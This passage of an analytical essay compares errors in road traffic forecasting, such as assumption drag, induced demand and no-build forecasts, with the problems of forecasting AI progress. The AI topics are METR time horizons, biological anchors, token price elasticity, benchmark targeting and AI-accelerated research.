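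They blame assumption drag, the political scientist William Ascher's term for the continued use of an assumption after the data have contradicted it. Even a plausible assumption can cause a large error. If a forecaster expects no growth and traffic grows by 4.5 percent a year, traffic will be 9 percent above the forecast after two years, which is easy to dismiss, and 55 percent above it after ten.

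Only part of the Danish error fits Ascher's definition. A planner who approved a road in 1980 had no data on the coming boom, so that forecast was an overreaction to a few bad years. By 1986, a planner still using the same assumption was ignoring several years of growth. The 55 percent probably includes both mistakes. Updating the models faster would have helped in 1986, but the 1980 planners erred by updating too readily.

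### When driving levelled off

In the National Academies' road database, traffic was on average above forecast on roads that opened before 2003 and below forecast on later ones. The researchers who built the database compared this pattern with the distance driven per person in the United States, which grew rapidly in the 1980s and 1990s, levelled off and fell in the 2000s, and began rising again around 2013. When they excluded repaving projects, they found that traffic was above forecast while driving per person was growing and below forecast after it peaked.

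Forecasters apparently expected too little growth in the early period and too much in the later one. In counties whose population grew by more than 1 percent, traffic averaged 12.8 percent below forecast, compared with 8 to 9 percent below in stable or shrinking counties, which also suggests that some forecasts probably assumed growth that didn't happen. The researchers say the link with driving per person is only a possibility, since fuel prices and the economy affect both.

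The Great Recession explains part of the reversal. The researchers estimated that traffic falls by about 3 percent for each percentage point that unemployment rises, and used this to work out what traffic would have been without the recession. If unemployment in a county was 5 percent in 2007 and 9 percent when a road opened, they would raise the road's traffic count by about 12 percent. A count of 10,000 vehicles, which is 9 percent below a forecast of 11,000, would become 11,200, or 2 percent above it.

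For roads that opened between 2008 and 2014, this correction moves the average from 8.2 percent below forecast to 1.9 percent above. For all 1,291 projects, the average moves from 5.6 percent below to 1.3 percent above. The spread of errors grows slightly, so the recession explains the bias but not the spread. Some of the difference between older and newer roads also remains. Nobody could have made this correction in advance, because it requires the unemployment rate in the opening year.

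### Why travel models beat simple extrapolation

In the same database, regional travel models were more accurate than simple extensions of past traffic counts. The researchers think this is because a model accounts for the causes of traffic, such as new housing or a new road nearby, while a trend in past counts reflects only what has already happened on that road. Forecasters who combined the two methods did almost as well as those who used a model alone, so adding the trend seems to have made the forecasts slightly worse.

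Forecasters who use a model still have to choose which period of the past to trust. The Danish forecasters used models, and the old assumption entered their forecasts through the calibration. A travel model helps with changes that it represents, such as a new suburb, if the planners' figures are right. It doesn't help much if everyone starts driving more for reasons outside the model.

### Two trends in early 2025

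AI forecasters faced the Danish problem in early 2025. METR's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but it seemed to have grown faster since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) reports that METR had mentioned that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months, based on only six data points.

Todd says it was unclear whether the faster trend would continue, so he often put his forecasts halfway between it and the slower one. The faster trend did continue, and his forecasts were too low. By the end of 2025 he had switched to the faster trend, and he reports that his forecasts became more accurate.

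A forecast halfway between two trends is a reasonable hedge if you have to give a single number. It will be wrong whichever trend holds, but less wrong than picking the wrong trend. The range around it should still reach both trends, and Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made the mistake of giving too narrow a range in January 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon, at a 50 percent success rate, by the end of the year. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. In the data METR had published by then, the trend since 2019 led to about 20 hours, the trend since 2023 to 26, and the trend since 2024 to 62. Her central forecast was near the two slower trends, and the fastest was well outside her range.

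In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, half of what Cotra had forecast for December, and she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. The measurement was very imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Two weeks after her January forecast, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, on which the recent trends looked steeper. The table below applies each of the report's three doubling times starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes. The last column gives the date when the horizon would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

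| Trend since | Doubling time | Horizon at end of 2026 | 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 22 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours | August 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 124 hours | February 2027 |

The choice of period moves the date by 17 months, although all three rows use the same measurements and formula. METR still uses these tasks, but it corrected a calculation error in March 2026, so the exact dates would now differ a little.

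Some forecasters kept using the slow trend long after this. In spring 2026 the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still implied one doubling about every seven months, although METR had already published the faster figures. That looks like assumption drag, though some of the experts may have had a reason to expect a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company can speed up progress by moving computing power into a productive method, but only until most of it is already there.

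The Danish and AI cases do not support a common rule about how much weight to give recent data. Danish planners relied on a few unusual years when they should have kept to the long trend. Some AI forecasters made the opposite mistake in 2025 by keeping to the long trend instead of relying on a few unusual months.

### Is the faster trend real?

The evidence for how fast time horizons are growing is better than the evidence for how long they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. But if the human times were systematically wrong by about as much as individual workers differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of 131 days, that would move a forecast date by about five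 months, much less than the choice of trend does.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that horizons on a separate machine learning benchmark doubled every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026 (interval 3.8 to 5.8), close to METR's figure of 4.3 months since 2023. The horizons themselves differ much more. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 38 hours on WeirdML, about three times METR's estimate.

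However, multiplying a task's length by ten does not always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, and then rises steadily. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The time horizon of leading models rose from under 4 minutes with GPT-4 to about an hour with Claude Sonnet 3.7, so part of the apparent speed-up may come from crossing the range where difficulty hardly rises. This can't be the whole explanation, because the horizon kept doubling in less than four months above that range, from 2 hours for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026.

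The more serious objection is that benchmark results may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimated METR horizons with data on how AI performs on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, AI would handle tasks of a given length in real work about 15 to 22 months after it did so on the benchmark. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October 2026. If that continued, the delay would keep growing, but four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that AI agents do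 worse on messier ones.

### Biological anchors

Cotra also wrote the best-known structural forecast of AI, the 2020 biological anchors report. A structural forecast predicts an outcome from its causes instead of extending its past trend. Cotra treated computing power as the cause, and estimated how much of it developers would need to train an AI that could transform the economy and when they could afford that much.

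Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes the two halves. For the amount needed, Cotra used six guesses based on biology, such as the computation that a human brain performs while growing up, or all the computation by animal brains over the course of evolution. She gave each guess a weight. For the amount affordable, she projected three trends: spending on computing, the price of computing, and algorithmic progress, which means getting the same result with less computing. Multiplying them together gives the growth of "effective compute". A simplified version of the calculation is:

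years to wait = log10(compute needed / effective compute now) / log10(yearly growth factor)

The central date in Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast was in the 2050s, which few AI forecasters would now defend. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces the error to the inputs. Cotra's trends for spending and prices were fairly close, though she left out the growing length of training runs. She greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming about 30 percent a year when Epoch AI's later data show about 200 percent. The computing power used in training grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms made each unit about 3 times as useful each year, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year.

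The sources disagree about the growth that the old forecasts implied. Alexander gives 3.6-fold a year for Cotra's model and for a later one by Tom Davidson, but this is also his figure for actual growth in computing power alone, so he may have mixed up two numbers. *Takeoff speeds update*, which reruns Davidson's model with newer data, gives about 2.5-fold. The simple formula favours the lower figure. Alexander describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to the target as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Starting in mid-2020:

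| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (old assumption, *Takeoff speeds update*) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (old assumption, Alexander) | 22 | 2042 |
| 5.8-fold (2.5-fold with only algorithmic progress corrected) | 16 | 2036 |
| 10.7-fold (Epoch AI's data) | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the assumption about algorithmic progress alone moves the date by 14 years. The strange biological guesses attracted most of the criticism but mattered less. A tenfold error in the compute needed moves the date by two and a half years in the first row and one year in the last. Alexander adds that the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the result.

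Cotra's 30 percent came mainly from a paper on image recognition. In it, Hernandez and Brown found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months, which is 68 percent progress a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers could work directly on improving results on an image benchmark but not on improving an AI that did not exist yet. Later research showed that progress is much faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found, than on easy ones like this benchmark. Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on this input and had spent the least time on it.

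Hardly any other data existed in 2020, so this was not assumption drag then, but it later became closer to it. In 2022 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the computing needed was halving every nine months, or about 150 percent progress a year. Davidson's model came out the following year and, by Alexander's account, used a figure for the same input that was far too low. Adding AI's effect on its own development moved Davidson's median date only from 2053 to 2043.

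Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 for AGI when run with Epoch AI's data, and he counts this in the method's favour. But the result only matches what many forecasters now believe, and nobody knows yet whether they are right. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* objects that the compute needed for AGI was the hard part to estimate. That estimate remains untested, even if the other inputs prove accurate.

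### Trend lines against structural models

Models beat simple extrapolation in road forecasting, but they have not done so in AI's short record. The biological anchors model performed worse than the faster METR trend has so far, although they forecast different things and only the trend has been tested. The AI Futures Project's structural model also did not predict the speed-up at Anthropic that METR estimated in November 2026.

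Lifland and colleagues then estimated in several ways when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive, an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using it:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Structural model, August, Kokotajlo's settings | 50% chance before 2029 |
| Trend in staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Trend in the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | late 2027 |
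| Trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Structural model, only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The structural model gave the latest date before METR's estimate and the earliest after it, so the new data mattered more than the choice of method. The simple trends fall in between, but most of them leave out the further speed-up that could come from AI doing AI research. It is too early to check any of these dates against events.

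The difference from roads is probably due in part to the quality of the inputs. A travel model uses a census and a map of the road network. Costa found that AI companies keep many of the corresponding figures secret, so a modeller has to guess the relationships that a road planner can measure.

Structural models do make errors easier to find. Alexander could see which of Cotra's inputs had failed, replace it and get a new date. When a trend line misses, the forecaster learns only that growth was faster or slower than before. Cotra's model would have been more useful if she had given its main inputs as ranges. Marius Hobbhahn, another forecaster, criticised it for using single values for algorithmic progress and computing prices. According to Alexander, it gave a less than 10 percent chance of a date as early as today's median.

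### Signs of the next break

Exponential trends have misled people before. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the historian Henry Adams took the doubling rate of coal production as a general law and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later argued that each technology levels off but a new one takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. His version is harder to refute, but it gives no way to predict when the next technology will take over, and a ten-year gap would make most AI forecasts wrong.

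The trend gives little warning before it breaks. The first half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and METR explains that if it fitted an S-curve to the present data, small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. Even a break that has already happened is hard to see. Over one year, a doubling time of 89 days gives 17-fold growth and one of 197 days gives 3.6-fold growth. Those results differ by a factor of 4.8, while the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of 12. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement was becoming harder.

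Forecasters therefore need to watch the inputs, and computing power is the easiest to follow. If it stopped growing while algorithmic progress continued at 3-fold a year, effective compute would grow at less than half its former speed on a logarithmic scale. The slowdown would probably be worse, because researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. There was no sign of such a slowdown in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power in Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled in one quarter.

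A shortage of training text could also slow progress. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, cites an Epoch AI projection that developers will use up high-quality text between 2026 and 2032. That range is so wide that it is little help in predicting when the trend would break. Text may also matter less as companies put more of their computing power into reinforcement learning.

Automated research could break the trend in the other direction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's evidence as showing that AI now causes most of the speed-up at Anthropic. She adds that new ideas get harder to find, so AI would have to speed up researchers more and more to keep the new pace. Slower progress despite growing help from AI would suggest diminishing returns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR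 had observed no bottleneck strong enough to stop further acceleration.

Outsiders can't properly check whether the trend has changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Danish planners could count cars, but a forecaster outside the AI companies may have to wait for new models to come out before learning of a change.

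## Induced demand and forecasts that change their own outcome

Oil crises and recessions change traffic regardless of what planners do, but planners also change it themselves. A wider road attracts trips that people would not otherwise have made, and a forecast of heavy traffic is often the reason for widening it. Planners who ignore these extra trips will predict too little traffic on new roads, which may be why Norway's toll-free roads carried 19 percent more traffic than forecast. *Traffic Forecasts Ignoring Induced Demand* (Næss, Nicolaisen and Strand, 2012) reports that Norwegian traffic models generally left these trips out until the late 1990s, when planners probably prepared many of those forecasts. AI has several such effects too, but they don't all push in the same direction.

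### How a wider road fills up

Suppose a rush-hour drive takes 30 minutes and a new lane cuts it to 20. Drivers who used back streets, or left home at six to avoid the jam, return to the main road at eight, which mostly moves existing traffic around. But some people switch from the train to the car, and others start shopping farther away. Over the next few years, builders put up houses along the faster road, and a bus company that has lost passengers may cut its service, which pushes more people into cars. Each extra car slows the others, so the drive gets longer until it stops attracting new drivers, perhaps at 28 minutes.

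Næss and colleagues count only new driving as induced traffic and exclude cars that changed route or departure time. A four-step model can include much of this induced traffic if the forecaster feeds the shorter travel times back into the earlier steps. In many simpler models, a new road changes only the last step, so drivers choose different routes but make the same trips.

The usual measure of the effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in distance driven for each 1 percent change in road capacity. Capacity here means the length of the roads times their number of lanes. For larger changes:

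traffic after / traffic before = (capacity after / capacity before)^elasticity

If a city adds 10 percent to its lanes and the elasticity is 0.4, traffic grows by 3.9 percent and each lane carries 5.6 percent fewer cars. If the elasticity is 1, traffic grows by 10 percent and every lane is as full as before.

### Estimates near 1

Cities with more roads have more traffic, but this might only mean that governments build roads where traffic is growing. To address this problem, Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, used old maps to predict the amount of interstate highway in 228 US metropolitan areas. The maps showed a 1947 highway plan, the railways of 1898 and explorers' routes from 1835 to 1850. These maps help predict where roads are today, but the explorers could hardly have anticipated modern traffic. The preferred estimate of the elasticity of traffic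 with respect to the amount of interstate highway was 1.03, with a margin of error of 0.21. With the same controls, the estimate was 1.10 using the highway plan alone and 0.75 using the explorers' routes alone.

The extra traffic came from residents driving more, from trucks and from people moving into the area. Only 0 to 10 percent of it came from other roads. Some of the new residents would have driven elsewhere, so the effect on driving nationwide is probably smaller than the effect in one city.

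Older studies mostly found elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, though a 1995 study by Mark Hansen, described in the transport magazine ACCESS, found that traffic grew by 9 percent within three or four years for every 10 percent of added capacity. *Induced Travel Estimation Revisited* (Manville 2024) reviews newer studies of Japan, Europe and US states, nearly all of which found an elasticity of about 1. One study found 0.8 in the places with the most traffic and up to 1.45 elsewhere, but the 0.8 was not statistically distinguishable from 1.

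Many practitioners still doubt the result. On a panel convened by a Californian regional planning agency in 2023, most academics accepted an elasticity of 1, but most practitioners did not. Some objected that driving had been falling in many places. Manville replies that they were confusing the amount of driving with its response to new lanes, which can stay the same while the total falls. Sceptics also cite Robert Cervero's 2002 study of 24 Californian freeway projects, which found an elasticity of about 0.4. But Cervero counted traffic only near the widened roads, and 19 of the 24 projects were segments of larger widenings in four counties. Manville's defence of 1 as an average for free urban freeways seems sound, though the elasticity for any single road may be far from 1.

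Much induced traffic takes years to appear. *Transport modelling in the context of the 'predict and provide' paradigm* (Næss, Andersen and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of 45 Danish roads on which induced traffic averaged 9 percent in the first year. On the few roads with later counts, it was typically two or three times as high after four years. If a forecast omitted induced traffic but was otherwise perfect, an audit would find traffic 9 percent above the forecast in the first year and 18 to 27 percent above it after four years. The first-year counts that Flyvbjerg and colleagues used therefore miss much of this error.

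### A 5 percent traffic error in Copenhagen

When a new road draws more traffic than forecast, more people use it, but the extra cars reduce the time savings that usually make up most of its estimated benefits. Næss and colleagues had a consultancy appraise Nordhavnsvej, a planned 1,650-metre road in a congested part of Copenhagen, twice with the same traffic model. One version let people change how often they travelled, where they went and whether they drove, while the other let them change only their route.

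| Estimate | With induced traffic | Without | 
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles a day | 22,820 | 21,740 |
| Value of time saved (million kroner) | 2,749 | 4,589 |
| Net present value (million kroner) | 403 | 2,157 |
| Internal rate of return | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| Change in CO2 emissions (tons) | +1,525 | −897 |

Induced traffic increased the number of vehicles by 5 percent but cut the time savings by 40 percent and the net present value (the value of all benefits minus all costs) by 81 percent. The drivers who would have used the network anyway bore the loss. Car drivers among them saved 834 hours per weekday instead of 1,282, while the additional car drivers gained only 37 hours.

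If the version with induced traffic is right, an audit would find an error of only +5 percent in the version without it, which is excellent for a road forecast. Yet that forecast overstated the project's net value more than fivefold. Both versions are model results, not measurements, and the one with induced traffic includes only the short-term effect, so the true difference may be larger.

The effect depends on how full the roads already are. Næss and colleagues ran a more limited test on the planned Frederikssund motorway, outside the densest part of the region. Induced traffic was higher there, at 10 to 11 percent, but it reduced the first year's time savings by only 2.7 percent, because the road still had room.

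### Traffic on roads that nobody built

Planners estimate a road's benefit as the difference between a forecast with the road and one without it, called the no-build forecast. Auditors had long ignored the no-build forecast because once a road opens, nobody can count the traffic that would have existed without it.

In a 2013 conference paper, later published in a journal as *Roads to nowhere* (2015), Nicolaisen and Næss found 35 Danish and British road projects where traffic without the new road could be counted, because the government had abandoned or delayed the road or because construction had not yet disturbed traffic by the forecast year. Actual traffic averaged 7 percent below the no-build forecast, with a 95 percent interval from 3 to 11 percent below.

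The likely cause is that planners had usually assumed traffic would grow at a fixed rate. As a road gets more crowded, some drivers change their plans rather than queue for longer, so growth slows. Past growth rates may also be too high for a no-build forecast, because part of that growth came from earlier road building.

Selection may explain some of the 7 percent. A government is more likely to drop or postpone a road if traffic is growing slowly, so no-build forecasts for the roads that did go ahead may have been more accurate.

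An error of 7 percent can still matter a lot near the limit of a road's capacity. Nicolaisen and Næss give the example of a lane that can carry 2,000 vehicles an hour. Raising its traffic by 5 percent, from 1,000 to 1,050, hardly affects speed. The same percentage increase from 1,900 to 1,995 takes traffic from 21 percent slower than on an empty road to 43 percent slower.

Both errors exaggerate the project's benefits. Suppose planners forecast that a trip will take 20 minutes without a new road and 10 minutes with it, a saving of 10. If they overestimated traffic without the road, that trip might really take 17 minutes. If they also ignored induced traffic, the trip with the road might take 12. The real saving is then 5 minutes, half the forecast, but an audit of the finished road would find only the 2-minute error in the forecast for the trip with the road.

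Some decision makers know about induced traffic and count it when it helps their case. A Danish member of parliament told Næss and colleagues that the planned Fehmarn Belt link to Germany needed induced traffic to pay for itself, so the economic case included it. Politicians were less keen to include it in the environmental assessment.

### Cheaper AI and more use

A lower price is the closest AI counterpart to a faster road. Companies charge for AI by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the price of a million input tokens fell 600-fold, from $60 for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 for a comparable or better model by early 2026.

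The formula for price works like the one for roads, except that use rises when the price falls:

use after / use before = (price after / price before)^(−elasticity)

Spending is price times use. A 90 percent price cut has these effects:

| Elasticity | Use | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as high | halved |
| 1.0 | 10 times as high | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 13 times as high | up 26% |
| 1.3 | 20 times as high | doubled |

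Spending therefore rises after a price cut only if the elasticity is above 1. Economists call such a rise a Jevons effect, after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. If companies become ten times more efficient at using computing power and pass all the savings on to customers, they will need twice as many chips at an elasticity of 1.3, but half as many at 0.7.

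Measured elasticities are close to the dividing line of 1. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate short-run values just above 1 and see limited scope for a Jevons effect. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) estimate about 0.7 for a typical model version on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between AI models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic but reports that some very cheap models led people to use AI for far more tasks.

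A forecast of the whole market can't use these figures directly. When one model gets cheaper, some of its new customers come from rivals, much like drivers who change routes. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that some new models mainly attract new users while others mainly take use from competitors. The elasticity for all models together should therefore be lower than for a single one. On the other hand, short-run estimates leave out products that developers will build once AI is cheap enough, as short-run road studies leave out new suburbs. The figure of 0.7 may also be too low because more expensive models may be better in ways the data don't show, which would hide some of the effect of price. Zhang and colleagues note that an elasticity that low is hard to reconcile with profitable pricing, since a seller facing it could earn more by charging more.

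### Can price explain the revenue surprise?

AI company revenue in 2025 was almost twice what survey respondents had forecast. Cheaper AI may be one reason, but it does not seem to explain the growth by itself. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of AI capability falls by 71 percent a year. That would raise spending by 13 percent a year if the price elasticity of demand were 1.1, and by 45 percent if it were 1.3. Epoch AI estimates that the leading companies' combined revenue rose about 4.8-fold in 2025. For price alone to explain that increase, the elasticity would have to be about 2.3, far above any of the measured values.

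Falling prices also can't explain why forecasters were surprised unless the effect of those prices grew. Many respondents extrapolated from earlier growth of two to three times a year. Prices were already falling in those years, so the trend included their effect.

Better models were probably more important than lower prices. Zhang and colleagues estimate that improving a version's capability by one standard deviation multiplies its share of use by about 15, whereas halving its price raises that share by only about 60 percent. These figures measure competition between models, not the size of the market, but they suggest that customers care a lot about quality. When a model can do a job that no earlier model could, it creates demand that no price cut would have produced, much as a new town creates traffic that an extra lane would not.

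Token use gives a similar result. Weekly volume on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, nearly 14,000-fold. If the quality-adjusted price fell by 71 percent a year, it fell about 27-fold over that period, which at an elasticity of 1.3 would account for a 73-fold rise in use. OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market that excludes the AI companies' own consumer products and large negotiated contracts. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that its volume grew no faster than the number of tokens Google processes across all its products.

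A forecast of AI revenue needs separate assumptions about prices, capabilities and the number of users. If a trend already includes induced demand, adding a correction for it would count the effect twice.

### Forecasts that attract money

For decades, many road agencies forecast traffic and then built enough road to carry it, an approach called "predict and provide". The new roads induced traffic, which made the forecasts look right. Næss, Andersen and colleagues found that Scandinavian planners use models mainly to decide where and when to build a road, not whether to. Induced traffic differs little between two routes for the same road, so leaving it out of the model seems harmless to people who have already decided to build.

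AI forecasts could fulfil themselves in a similar way. If investors believe that AI will be very powerful in five years, they will pay for more computing power, and AI will improve faster. Zhang and colleagues cite planned capital spending of about $325 billion by the four largest US cloud companies in 2025, and forecasts of more than $500 billion for 2026.

The effect on dates may be smaller than these sums suggest. The figures Scott Alexander used to update the biological anchors model imply that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. If a persuasive forecast doubled the computing power available at every future date, and algorithms improved at the same rate as before, any threshold would be reached about three and a half months earlier (log(2) / log(10.7) = 0.29 years). A forecast that raised the growth rate itself would have a larger effect.

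Competition can also make forecasts self-fulfilling. Zhang and colleagues report that a leading model version loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks, and that newer versions from rivals take about four-fifths of what it loses. A company that expects rivals to improve quickly therefore has a strong reason to speed up its own work, which produces the rapid progress its rivals feared.

Nobody knows how much of the investment is due to forecasts. Investors and forecasters both react to the same new models, so they may become optimistic together without either influencing the other. Duranton and Turner could use old maps to separate cause from effect, but there is no obvious equivalent for AI forecasts.

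Rail forecasts also show the limits of self-fulfilment. Inflated forecasts helped promoters get money, and governments built the railways, but on average only half the expected passengers came. Similarly, a forecast can get data centres built much more easily than it can make customers pay for what the centres produce. Forecasts of spending and computing power are therefore more likely to fulfil themselves than forecasts of revenue.

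### Benchmarks that become targets

Publishing a benchmark can change what AI companies work on. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. Several respondents to the 2025 survey gave this as a reason to expect fast progress on the benchmark.

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified nevertheless turned out too high. Many respondents thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores on the hacking benchmark Cybench, because these would suggest that the models were dangerous, but the best score was 20 points above the median forecast. So reasoning about companies' incentives didn't help much on either test.

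The larger problem is that training for a test can raise a model's score more than its ability. Suppose practice on similar problems raises a model's score from 60 to 80 percent, while its score on unfamiliar problems of equal difficulty rises only from 60 to 65. A forecast of 80 percent would be correct, but anyone who used it to predict the model's usefulness at work would expect four times the real improvement. Researchers can estimate the gap by writing new problems, keeping them secret and comparing the model's scores on the old and new problems. Traffic counts don't have this problem, because they directly measure what planners want to predict, the number of cars on the road.

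This affects timelines more than it affects short-range benchmark forecasts. If a forecaster treats a certain score as the threshold for automating a job, companies may reach that score well before they can automate the job. Naam found that AI handles much shorter tasks in AI companies' own research than METR's benchmark suggests. That gap fits this explanation, but it could also arise because ordinary work is messier than a test.

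### When AI speeds up AI research

Congestion limits induced traffic because every additional driver makes the next trip slower, so traffic eventually settles at some level. Duranton and Turner found signs of this. In areas with 10 percent more traffic per lane than others, traffic per lane grew by 1 to 2 percent less over the following decade.

Congestion limits some AI use much as it limits traffic on roads. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how cheaper tokens bring in new uses, so a service can become more efficient and still be congested. The comparison with roads is only partial, because an AI company can raise prices or limit use, and it earns money from full servers, while a full toll-free road brings only delay.

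AI research may work the other way round, since better AI can help researchers build still better AI. A simple model of this is:

dA/dt = g·A^b

Here A is the level of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and g sets the overall pace. AI's help with research raises the exponent b, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it. If b is 0, the rate of progress doesn't depend on present capability, so A rises in a straight line.

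Starting from A = 1, the solutions are:

- b below 1: A = (1 + (1 − b)·g·t)^(1/(1 − b)), and each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- b equal to 1: A = e^(g·t), and all doublings take equally long.
- b above 1: A = (1 − (b − 1)·g·t)^(−1/(b − 1)), and each doubling is faster than the one before.

The table shows how many months each doubling takes if g is 0.69 a year, which makes A double every 12 months when b is 1.

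| Doubling | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Second | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| Third | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Fourth | 41 | 12 | 4 |

With b at 1.5, the formula gives infinite capability after 35 months. This can't happen in reality, since researchers would run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments, and b would fall. Even so, the model shows that feedback alone doesn't imply an explosion. With b at 0.5, AI still helps to improve AI, but percentage growth slows.

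The exponent b also determines how an error in the starting value of A changes over time. Suppose two forecasters use the same model but start with values of A that are 10 percent apart. After two years, their forecasts differ by 6 percent if b is 0.5, 10 percent if b is 1, and 39 percent if b is 1.5. Traffic near its settled level behaves like the first case, because congestion gradually removes the difference. With strong research feedback, as in the third case, a small error in measuring today's AI grows into a large error in the forecast.

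It is hard to estimate b from the record so far. After one year, the three values of b give capability levels of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3, and the measurement error in METR's time horizons is far larger than these differences. A steady exponential trend doesn't prove that b is 1. If growing budgets and computing power make g itself rise at a constant rate n, then with b below 1 capability eventually grows at the rate n / (1 − b). With b at 0.5, that is twice the growth rate of g. The trend would look steady until the budgets stopped growing, and then slow down.

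For the same reason, METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed is consistent with b being above 1 but doesn't establish it. Progress would also have sped up if b were below 1 and the company had greatly increased its computing power. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how much computing power and staff time went into the work, which AI companies mostly keep secret.

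### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. California treats additional driving as environmental damage, and agencies that plan new lanes may have to offset it. The state's preferred calculator, which assumes an elasticity of 1, predicts that adding 20 lane miles of freeway in the Riverside–San Bernardino area would produce about 100 million extra vehicle miles a year. Manville reports that local agencies fear such projects will become too expensive. If an agency cancels new lanes because of the forecast, the extra traffic will never appear, and nobody can check whether the forecast was right.

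AI companies sometimes respond to warnings in a similar way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay, so it seems to have been a response to expected risks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, which directly slows the feedback that b represents.

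So far, caution of this type has probably changed dates very little. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and other companies aren't bound by it. A six-week postponement would require all AI progress to stop while one training run is on hold.

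Anyone judging such a measure needs a forecast of what would happen without it, like the no-build forecast for a road. Suppose a law took effect in December 2026 that required every AI company to wait six weeks before a large training run. Anthropic was going to wait anyway, so the law would not have caused Anthropic's delay. An evaluator who assumed that companies would take no precautions without the law would overestimate its effect, as road planners overestimated the benefit of new roads by assuming that drivers would otherwise keep joining the queue.

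But a no-action forecast can also err in the other direction. Recent capability forecasts have mostly been too low, so a no-action forecast built on them would understate how quickly AI would advance without the law. If faster progress means more harm, the law would look less useful than it is. The two road errors both favour building, but these two bias the assessment of a law in opposite directions, so there is no standard correction for an AI policy forecast.

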